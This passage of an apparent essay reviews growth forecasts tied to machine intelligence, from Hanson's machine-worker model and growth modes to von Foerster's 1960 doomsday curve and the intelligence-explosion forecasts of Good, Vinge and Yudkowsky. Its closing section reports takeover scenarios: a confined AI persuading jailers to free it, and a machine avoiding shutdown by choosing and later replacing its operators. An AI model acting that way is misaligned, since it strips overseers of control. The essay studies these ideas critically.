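| All three exponents a fifth larger, technical progress lower to match | 4.3% | About 150% | Under 6 months |
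| Computer prices halve every four years | 3.6% | 25% | 34 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

The second case allows for jobs that only people can do, such as serving customers who value being served by a human. These jobs slow growth, but it is still about seven times faster than before.

The last row, which matters more, shows that if computers stopped getting cheaper, replacing every worker with a machine would raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 per cent. In this version of the model, most of the acceleration comes from applying the rapid fall in computer prices to the whole labour force. That is a strong assumption for physical work, because the price of a machine plumber includes a body, and the halving of chip prices every two years is no reason to expect the same of motors and joints.

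Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, known as learning by doing. General technology depends on the economy's total past output, and computer prices depend on the total number of computers ever made. He chose the strength of both effects to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. When he then cut the human share of output from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time fell to 13 months. In the main model, the same cut only shortens it to 14 years. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth speeds up without limit.

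This version is too sensitive to its chosen values to use as a forecast. Hanson's values put the existing economy just short of the point where growth runs away, so machines taking over less than 4 per cent of the human share would produce growth of about 90 per cent a year, which no country has ever sustained. If the value for learning in computer manufacture were 0.93 instead of 0.89, the formula would give runaway growth even before machines replaced anyone.

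Hanson did not rely on this kind of model. When a reader suggested one in October 1998, he replied in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) that economists agree less about how to build such models and that they produce large changes in growth more easily. He had assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup".

### Why wages rise and then fall

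Before machine workers are worth buying, people receive a constant share of output. Output grows at 4.3 per cent a year and the population at 1.5 per cent, so the average wage rises by 2.8 per cent a year. Better computers help raise wages by making human work more productive.

Afterwards, employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs. If the interest rate is steady, wages halve every two years, just as computer prices do. A salary of $40,000 would shrink to $1,250 in ten years. Output would grow about ninetyfold in that time, but the number of machine workers would grow nearly three-thousandfold, so output per worker would fall. Hanson compares this to Thomas Malthus's theory that a population grows until its members can barely support themselves. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, because a machine may need only electricity, repairs and somewhere to run.

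The fall in wages depends on details that do not affect the growth result. If customers keep spending a constant share of income on services that only people can provide, wages rise with output. In the case with a human share of 0.05, wages would grow by about 30 per cent a year. Even if they fell by four fifths at the changeover, they would recover in under six years.

Wages also depend on what technical progress improves. In an earlier version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020) simplify Hanson's model and show that wages level off instead of falling if progress improves equipment but not machine workers. Wages can even rise quickly if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people and natural resources are not scarce, because people then gain from doing the work that suits them best. Hanson's version, in which a machine is an exact replacement for a person and its price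 keeps falling, is one of the worst cases for wages.

### Owners, and the question of who buys the output

People who own capital can still get richer while wages collapse. If humans as a group keep a constant fraction of all capital, including the earnings of machine workers, their total income grows as fast as the economy. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he and Hanson agreed on an outcome in which people and machines both earn subsistence wages, but people consume far more because they own land, capital and large numbers of robots.

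This reassurance is about the average. A person with no savings, house or claim on anyone else's income has only a wage. Hanson's equations do not determine how ownership is divided, so they are compatible with both a world in which most people live well and one in which a few people own nearly everything.

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur who wrote a book on automation, thought the growth itself was impossible. In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, Ford (2009) argued that workers are also consumers, so when wages collapse, spending does too. Investment could not fill the gap, because businesses invest in the expectation of sales. Nor could rising share prices, since a company's value depends on its future sales. Investors would have to bet that rising asset prices would create the customers who justified those prices, which Ford called circular.

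Hanson answered that inequality might be unfair or politically dangerous but would not stop growth. Ford (2009) quotes him in *Why I Think Robin Hanson Is Wrong* as saying that "producers can focus on giving the rich what they want".

Hanson is right that money employers stop paying in wages goes to the owners of machines, who can spend or invest it. But Ford identified a condition that Hanson's model depends on, which is that owners keep building machines on a large scale while most customers lose their wages. If savers discount the future by 2 per cent a year and have the simple preferences that Hanson gives as an example, his equations imply that investment takes about three quarters of output after the change, up from a little over a third before. If owners bought gold instead, as Ford reported that some very wealthy people did during the 2008 financial crisis, the result could be a deep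 slump. Hanson's model can't show a slump because it describes only where an economy settles over the long run.

### One job at a time

In the simple model, computers go abruptly from doing a few things to being able to do any job. Hanson's second version makes the change gradual. He ranks all jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs below a certain point in the ranking, people do the rest, and that point rises as computers get cheaper. In the growth formula, α shrinks and γ grows a little with each job that computers take over.

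In 2008 Hanson compared machines taking over jobs to water rising over a landscape, with the jobs people do best on the high ground. When a machine takes over a job, the people who did it must look for other work, which pushes wages down, but doing that job more cheaply makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. In his example of the 1920s car factory, machines made cars cheap, which raised the pay of car designers and machinists and lowered that of saddle makers. Average wages rise as long as output per person grows faster than the share of jobs left to people shrinks.

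Many jobs might be about equally hard for machines. A small improvement would then let machines take over a large part of the economy at once. Hanson expected this if the first cheap machine workers were brain emulations, since they would be about as good as people at most things.

Hanson gives an example of how quickly computers could take over jobs. He supposes that, when jobs are ranked from people's smallest advantage over computers to their largest, the advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way along as it is one quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in just under four years.

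To take over the harder jobs, machines must cost a third as much relative to wages. Wages are also falling relative to output, because people are crowding into a third as many jobs, so output per person must rise ninefold relative to the cost of a machine. Cheaper computers account for nearly a fourfold change, and growth accounts for the rest. Over those four years output per person more than doubles, yet the average wage falls by about a fifth. Hanson assumed the 22 per cent growth for this example and did not derive it.

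In this version, wages can keep growing as machines take nearly all but the hardest jobs only if people's advantage over machines has no upper limit and rises steeply enough as jobs get harder.

In a third version, Hanson separates computer hardware from software and human labour from education. Only hardware gets cheaper quickly, while software costs as much to produce as other capital. The growth equation keeps almost the same form, so the result does not require software prices to fall as fast as hardware prices.

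### Testing the assumptions

Hanson assumes that capital never wears out and that investors can produce it instantly. Both assumptions are false, but neither affects the 45 per cent figure much. If machines wear out at a steady rate, they cost more per year to use, so employers adopt them later and output is lower. After that, costs and output still change at the same rates as they would without wear, and the growth formula depends only on those rates.

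Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, checked similar assumptions in a different model. They assumed no technical progress, no fall in computer prices, and a computing cost of $15,000 per machine worker. Growth passed 30 per cent a year if people saved a fifth of output. If capital wore out at about 30 per cent a year, people had to save two fifths, as some East Asian countries have done. Delays of a few years in building machine workers lowered growth only slightly. But the result depended on the brain's computing power. If a machine worker needed ten times as much computing, such fast growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

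These economists did not need to assume falling computer prices because they assumed that doubling all workers and capital doubles output. Hanson's exponents total only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70 per cent. This makes his model more cautious about how much extra inputs raise output, but also more dependent on falling computer prices.

Hanson assumes that interest rates are constant whenever growth is steady, so they can be much higher after the change than before. In 2008 he expected them to be about as high as the growth rate. A rise from 6 to 47 per cent would roughly double the yearly cost of a machine worker, which would delay the fall in wages by about two years. People's willingness to save is a more serious limit on how quickly the economy reaches its new growth rate. Hanson had made saving central in an essay a few months earlier, *Is a singularity just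 around the corner?* (1998), which attributes slow ordinary growth to human impatience.

The model does not explicitly include land or energy, but its exponents sum to 0.23 less than one, which has the same effect as including a scarce input in fixed supply. That allowance looks generous for natural resources, whose share of income Trammell and Korinek put below 5 per cent. They calculate that with a land share of 5 per cent, full automation would still raise the growth rate more than tenfold. They add that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

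At 45 per cent a year, output grows five-thousandfold in about 19 years. If energy use grew in proportion, it would by then equal all the sunlight reaching the ground. In Hanson's equation, growth never meets this limit because producers can always replace a scarce resource with more capital and labour. If they can do so only up to a point, growth slows to the rate at which people can find more of the resource. The model is therefore better evidence for a burst of very fast growth, lasting perhaps ten or twenty years, than for a new permanent rate.

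Hanson left out politics on purpose. When a reader asked whether he was assuming that intelligent machines would be slaves, he replied on 1 October 1998 that he was not, and that his results are the same either way. He accepted that governments might intervene, and said that the first step was to see what would happen if they did not. The model requires only that a machine's earnings repay whoever paid to build it, which can happen if the machine has an owner or if it works off its own debt. If a government limited the number of copies, the supply of machine workers could no longer rise with demand for labour, and the growth the model predicts would not follow.

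Hanson also left out machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the model covers large numbers of computers doing human-level work, but not a machine that could invent still more intelligent machines. This was a strength for Hanson's purpose, because his tenfold acceleration did not depend on any claim about superhuman minds.

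## Growth forecasts drawn from all of human history

Hanson's model of machine workers gives no date. Other forecasters don't model machines, and instead fit a curve to thousands of years of population or economic output and extend it into the future. Hanson also made a forecast of this kind, in the same month of 1998 as his model, as an alternative to a notorious curve from 1960.

### A population curve that reaches infinity

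Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people might be different. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

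growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from history. Solving for the population in year t gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the year in which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and N becomes infinite. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so the population never becomes infinite. On this curve, which is close to a hyperbola, each doubling takes about half the time remaining until t₀. With 64 years left the population doubles in 32, then in 16, then in 8.

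The three engineers fitted the curve to 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit gave K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, with t₀ uncertain by five and a half years either way. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

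Von Foerster and colleagues also argued that the date was stable. Using the population figures of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins are measured against the 1960 estimate, so they show that the estimates converged as data accumulated. They are not evidence that population would keep following the curve.

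### How the population left the curve

The middle column below comes from putting the middle of each year into the 1960 formula.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

The final population figure is a projection in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The forecast fails even at the late end of its error band, in 2032, because the formula with that date would still give a population far larger than the actual one.

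For about thirty years, though, the formula did well. Conventional demographic forecasts repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to TechSpot, while the hyperbola stayed close. The population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

The growth rate had stopped following the curve much earlier. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts its peak in the 1960s, just after the forecast came out, and the tendency of larger populations to grow faster began to weaken in the middle of that decade. But by 1974 the population was about 12 per cent above the curve, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast sound until the early 1990s. Under the formula, the population should have doubled again within 26 years of 1974.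 It took 48 years, as long as the previous doubling.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, while annual births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people. Current projections have the population peaking at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century. For most of history, more food and better technology had meant more surviving children. In the twentieth century people became richer and chose smaller families, which broke the link between more resources and more people.

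Cohen complains in Gibbs that von Foerster didn't allow for this choice. The equation doesn't, but the paper does. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady by halving the birth rate to a little above two children per family. Birth rates have since halved without any worldwide system of control. In 1960, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* told readers that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says von Foerster meant it partly to show how hopeless it is to assume that a complex system will keep obeying the same rule.

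The forecast therefore depended on a condition that stopped holding. The fit to two thousand years of data did not show when that would happen, and other forecasts that extend a long trend have the same weakness.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised May 2000) replaced the single accelerating curve with a few long periods, called growth modes, in which the economy doubles at regular intervals. Very rarely, a new way of producing things appears that grows much faster, and it eventually makes up most of the economy and determines the overall growth rate.

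Hanson used world product, the value of everything the world produces, instead of population, because output had grown faster than population in the last century or two. Since no one recorded world product in the Stone Age, the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population, assuming that people lived close to subsistence for most of history. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones from genetics, which gave him 54 data points going back to two million BC.

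The simplest way to combine the modes is to add them up, as if each were a separate economy that did not affect the others. That took four exponential terms, including one with a 58-year doubling time, beginning in 1730, that Hanson found hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He preferred a blended version, which joins an old mode x to a new mode y by the formula

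(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, because the two competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry it was 0.094. Hanson's explanation is that industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farms with better tools.

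The blended version needs only three modes. Hanson put the growth of animal brains before them for comparison, though brain size isn't a measure of economic output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown | 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 2^7.3, about 150 times | 8.9 |
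| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2^7.9, about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 2^7.2, about 140 times | More than 9.2 |

The 6.3 years in the last row is the doubling time the economy would approach later if nothing else intervened. In 2000 the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, even though industry was two centuries old. In the blended fit, the change to industry is so slow that the world was still in the middle of it.

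The blended fit missed the data by an average of 1.7 per cent, and the simple sum by 1.8 per cent. The best hyperbola missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favours the growth modes, since each of Hanson's fits has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. The difference is still large, and steady growth within each mode is at least a plausible explanation for the hyperbola's poor fit.

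Hanson also suggested that modes might follow one another because a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. The new mode would then exist on a small scale long before it changed the growth of the whole economy. Scientific journals, for example, had doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Hanson also pointed to the rapid growth of computing, but this alone is weak evidence of a new mode because, as he noted, fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

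### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Industry's doubling time was 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the speed-up from brains to hunting gives a next doubling time of 2.1 weeks. Using the speed-up from hunting to farming gives 1.3 weeks, and using the one from farming to industry gives 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

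An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would be nearly seven million times as large after a year. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6 per cent, for example from 5 per cent to 5.3 per cent. Within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. He expected such growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

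The forecast's precision depends heavily on the blended fit. The simple calculation gives doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up one copies, a roughly eightyfold range. Hanson's model of machine workers gives a doubling time of 18 months, between thirty and sixty times slower than the blended fit implies. Both the historical forecast and the machine-worker model suggest that growth could become much faster than anything in the industrial era, but living through it would be very different in each case.

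Growth up to 2026 also provides a test of the 6.3-year doubling time. With Hanson's values, the blended formula gives world growth of about 5.0 per cent a year in 2000, rising to about 5.7 per cent in 2026. Actual growth has been closer to 3 per cent, and the economy has not been moving towards a six-year doubling time. If the true figure for industry is nearer to the 15 years that Hanson observed, the speed-up from farming was about 60 times instead of 140. Another 60-fold speed-up would then give a doubling time of three months, which is still astonishingly fast but much slower than the two weeks people usually quote.

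### When the next mode would arrive

The date of the next growth mode is much less certain than its speed. To estimate the date, Hanson had to assume that some feature of a mode's length stays the same from one mode to the next, and he tried more than one such feature. In the table, "growth" means the number of times world product doubles during a mode.

| Version | Assumption | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
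| Simple sum | As much growth as in one of the last three modes | 1963, 2032 or 2066 |
| Simple sum | As many doublings as animal brain size | 2162 |
| Blended fit | As much growth as in farming or hunting | 1976 or 1996 |
| Blended fit | As many doublings as animal brain size | 2072 |
| Blended fit | As many of the mode's own doublings as in farming or hunting | 2067 or 2075 |
| Blended fit | As many of the mode's own doublings as animal brain size | 2120 |
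| 1998 estimate cited in Hanson's 2001 paper | Median | About 2025 |
| Another essay by Hanson from 1998 | Not comparable | About a century and a half away |

The version Hanson preferred gave 1976 or 1996, dates that had already passed when he published them. By then the industrial era had produced more growth than either hunting or farming had, although in the blended fit it was not yet dominant. Counting each mode's own doublings from the year it becomes dominant avoids the problem. Farming lasted about 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. If the industrial era also lasts 7.6 doublings, each taking 6.3 years and counted from 2020, it will end in about 2067.

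Both ways of counting are reasonable, and Hanson set them out openly, but switching between them can move the forecast date by ninety years, so the method gives only a rough date. Hanson concluded only that a dramatic change was likely "within the next century". The dates of 1963, 1976 and 1996 were wrong. The median of about 2025 has also passed without a new growth mode. This counts only mildly against the forecast, because a median leaves half the probability for later years.

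Hanson tested his method using only the data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The blended fit predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the dominance of industry in 2060 instead of 2020, but it gave nearly the same final doubling time, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that forecasts of timing were less reliable than forecasts of growth rates.

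That test begins when industry was already well under way, so it can't show whether a forecaster using the method would have foreseen a new mode. A harder test is whether someone in 1700 could have predicted industry from Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of about four or six years, close to Hanson's 6.3 and within a factor of four of the observed 15. But if the forecaster had assumed that farming would produce as much growth as hunting, they would have expected it to last until about AD 3200, more than a thousand years too late.

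### Few cases and uncertain data

Three past speed-ups are a small sample, and one of them compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of a human population. The results also depend on how history is divided. Counting the rise of cities or the spread of writing as separate modes would give smaller speed-ups and shorter intervals. Hanson accepted that his approach treats only a handful of changes, out of thousands, as fundamental, but replied that historians had long described hunting, farming and industry as the main stages. He also argued that sounding wild is a poor reason to dismiss the result, because an accurate forecast of farming or industry would once have sounded just as fantastic. In a later revision of the paper, also from 2000, he was more cautious and wrote that the history only weakly suggests a new mode within the century.

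The data for the earliest period are also sparse. Hanson's doubling time for hunting depends mainly on two population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. That is a fiftyfold increase in 1.25 million years, or one doubling every 220,000 years, which almost exactly matches his fit. If the first estimate were 50,000 people, the doubling time between those dates would be about 375,000 years, and the speed-up from hunting to farming would be more than 400-fold. Hanson had good reason to prefer these figures to the forty-year-old guesses they replaced, but they are still guesses, and a weak basis for saying that growth was steady for a million years. Growth could have stopped and restarted many times, and the data would not show it.

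Other researchers think that growth has accelerated more continuously. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that larger populations produce more ideas, which then support larger populations. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman used a version of this idea to model world product since 10,000 BC. Growth in his model tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks push it above or below its usual path, so the model gives a range of futures rather than a single date like von Foerster's. On the median path, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not expect this to happen, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has looked in recent decades, and he thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

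Random shocks help Roodman's model represent uncertainty, but they also make it harder to refute, because a long slowdown can be attributed to bad luck. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model would suggest. Population growth has slowed too, and TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 to Kremer's data weakens the link between a larger population and faster growth. These recent figures cover a tiny part of history, but they are the most reliable and include the largest populations.

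In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the figures for most of history before the modern era are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that the apparent pattern comes largely from the one large jump in growth around the industrial revolution. A history with a few separate jumps fits the data about as well as steady acceleration. This favours Hanson's description of the past over Roodman's, but it gives little support to Hanson's forecast, because jumps with different causes give no strong reason to expect another on schedule.

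Any reason to expect another jump must rest on what might cause it. In Kremer's account, growth accelerated because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, and this stopped when richer parents chose smaller families. Machine workers could restart the process, since extra output can be used to build more of them. Half of this argument can be drawn from Hanson's growth model, which uses no prehistoric data and would hold even if every figure before 1800 were wrong.

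## The forecast of a sudden intelligence explosion

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion concern how intelligent machines will become and how quickly, whereas Hanson's concern how much an economy of machines would produce. People have often confused the two, partly because both can involve a curve that runs to infinity. In a mailing-list message of July 2001, Yudkowsky gave the example of world population, whose curve then pointed to infinity in 2029, but wrote that this had "nothing to do with intelligence enhancement". He used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which our predictions break down.

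### Good's argument from machine design

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument runs as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
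3. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition makes it hard to deny that such a machine could improve on human designs. But an explosion also requires that the gains from successive redesigns not shrink too quickly, which the definition does not guarantee. If the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent more capable and each later one gains half as much as the one before, all the redesigns together add only about 21 per cent. If every redesign instead gains 10 per cent, ability doubles about every seven redesigns.

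The forecast also requires someone to build the first ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people could already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but said that double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one (quoted by Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*). Moravec later raised a similar doubt about who would pay for a machine as intelligent as a person.

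Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had argued that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough for a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Newton's brain was not much bigger than other people's, which gives some support to the idea that the increase would be small, but no one knew what the difference would cost in a machine.

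In 1962 Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by then, or by the end of the century, the deadline in his 1965 forecast. The later forecast is hard to score because "more probable than not" could mean 51 per cent or 95 per cent. His ideas about how to build and train the machine have held up better. He suspected that it would need brain-like networks with many parts working at once, and that people would train it by demonstration and reinforcement, much as they bring up a baby.

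Good recognized the danger of an intelligence explosion by 1959, when he wrote that it might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). His 1965 paper calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. According to Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

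### Vinge's window

Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023, but his more specific window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left.

Like Moravec, Vinge relied on the trend in computer hardware. He described a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing that gap would take fifty years. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he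 thought machines would become self-aware only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

The forecast is difficult to grade because AI is only one of four routes Vinge allowed. In the other three, large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If such partnerships count, someone could argue that the forecast came true early.

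Vinge expected the change to be very fast and probably to surprise even the researchers who caused it. He wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and said he could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind among the animals.

### From explosion to catastrophe

Yudkowsky adopted Good's mechanism and argued that it would likely lead to human extinction. His case begins with the speed of self-improvement. Computers already help engineers design better computers, yet this has not caused an explosion. In his post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky argues that this is because computers are not what limits engineers at the chip maker Intel. He estimates that giving them machines from ten years earlier or later would change the eighteen-month doubling time by perhaps a month. If the researcher is itself a program, however, he argues that each improvement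 also makes the researcher better.

In a 2008 debate, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights building an AI that could reprogram itself, "a brain in a box in a basement". His main evidence was biological. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but do no science, so he argued that a small change in design can make an enormous difference in ability. He also noted that natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind, and that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte.

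In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) finds this evidence weak. A short genome suggests that a short program could produce a human-level mind, but running or training that program might still take vast computing power. The comparison with chimpanzees is stronger, although human science also depends on language and knowledge accumulated over generations.

Yudkowsky also argued that intelligence helps a machine achieve whatever goal it has, but does not make the goal a good one. People care about many things, and a machine that protected only some of them could destroy the rest. Muehlhauser finds an early example in a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, in which machines built to guard people from harm interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need neither hate nor love you, but "you are made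 out of atoms which it can use for something else". More energy, materials and computers would help a machine with almost any goal, and being switched off would usually prevent it from reaching that goal.

Yudkowsky argues that people could not correct this mistake as they normally correct others, because if humanity lost to a superintelligent machine, no one would be left to try a better design. Vinge had already compared a confined machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. He thought that over years of its own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would set it free. Good pointed out in 1970 that a machine could avoid being switched off by recommending its own operators, seeing that they were well paid, and later replacing them with robots.

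Much of the argument depends on how quickly machines overtake people. If this took several decades, the machines' owners would see many small failures and could learn from them. Garfinkel notes that the classic presentations started from a sudden jump and based the rest of the argument on it, though he allows that a strong case might not need one. Yudkowsky's confidence nevertheless rose from around 50 per cent in the early 2010s to near certainty by 2022.

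Near certainty is hard to justify when a forecast depends on several claims. If the claims about speed, goals and correction each had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all three were true would be 73 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, each would need a chance of about 99.7 per cent. Yudkowsky distrusts such calculations because people who break a conclusion into stages tend to overlook other routes to it. A gradual route to the same disaster would raise the total probability, but the argument for that route could not rely on a sudden jump.

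### Yudkowsky's early dates

As a teenager, Yudkowsky expected the singularity soon and welcomed it. In *Nanotechnology*, an email he sent at seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) predicted it for "approximately 2025". He assumed that the brain needs 10^17 operations a second and that the best computers of the day could perform 10^12. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, so at eighteen months each, computers would match human researchers in about 2021. Computers would then do the research, and each doubling of their speed would halve the time needed for the next. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on, so computing power would become infinite after three years. In the same email he called the arguments "totally implausible", because a dish of bacteria does not outgrow the world in four days.

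By 1999 Yudkowsky feared that people would use nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to destroy the planet. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) presents AI as the way to prevent this: "we need to outrace nanotechnology". Its target for a self-improving AI was 2010, or preferably 2005. He described these dates as a deadline rather than the most likely date, so they should not be counted as failed forecasts.

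Garfinkel also quotes two forecasts: Yudkowsky's guess, in a 1999 essay, that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and a 2001 estimate that his institute's AI would surpass human ability between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Machines set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Missed |
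| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Computing power becomes infinite | About 2025 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity | 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses people | 2005–2020 | Missed |

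Yudkowsky has since disowned this work. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. Garfinkel replies that Yudkowsky's published account of his early errors is mostly about failing to see how dangerous AI was, and does not discuss his overconfidence about dates. One defender compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay. Garfinkel rejects the comparison because Yudkowsky had concluded that the technology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, and founded an institute to prevent it. Garfinkel also finds the old forecast strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

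Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked his examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects more strongly. He writes that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that those with cleaner records have mostly made no large claims. He advises readers to take Yudkowsky's general view seriously and adjust for his overconfidence. Garfinkel agrees that Yudkowsky is unusually original but replies that this is no reason to trust his probabilities. That reply is convincing for someone judging how likely extinction is, because Yudkowsky's old forecasts failed through overconfidence and critics suspect the same problem in his new one.

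### Foreseeing the end but not the date

Yudkowsky now says that no one can predict far in advance when human-level AI will arrive, but that some endpoints are predictable. In his 2021 dialogue with an imaginary Moravec, he argues that people could foresee in 1988 that AI would arrive eventually, because researchers kept making progress and the human brain proved that intelligence was possible. People likewise foresaw nuclear weapons and aircraft without knowing that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. He often makes the same point with chess, where a beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win.

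This is a good answer to the claim that the missed dates refute the danger. A bridge that was predicted to collapse by 2000 may be unsafe even if it is still standing in 2001. But the examples are better evidence that powerful AI will arrive than that it will cause extinction. Birds showed that flight was possible, and brains show that intelligence is possible, but no existing case shows what a machine far more intelligent than people would do. The beginner can predict defeat because the grandmaster is trying to win, whereas people disagree about whether an AI would work against us.

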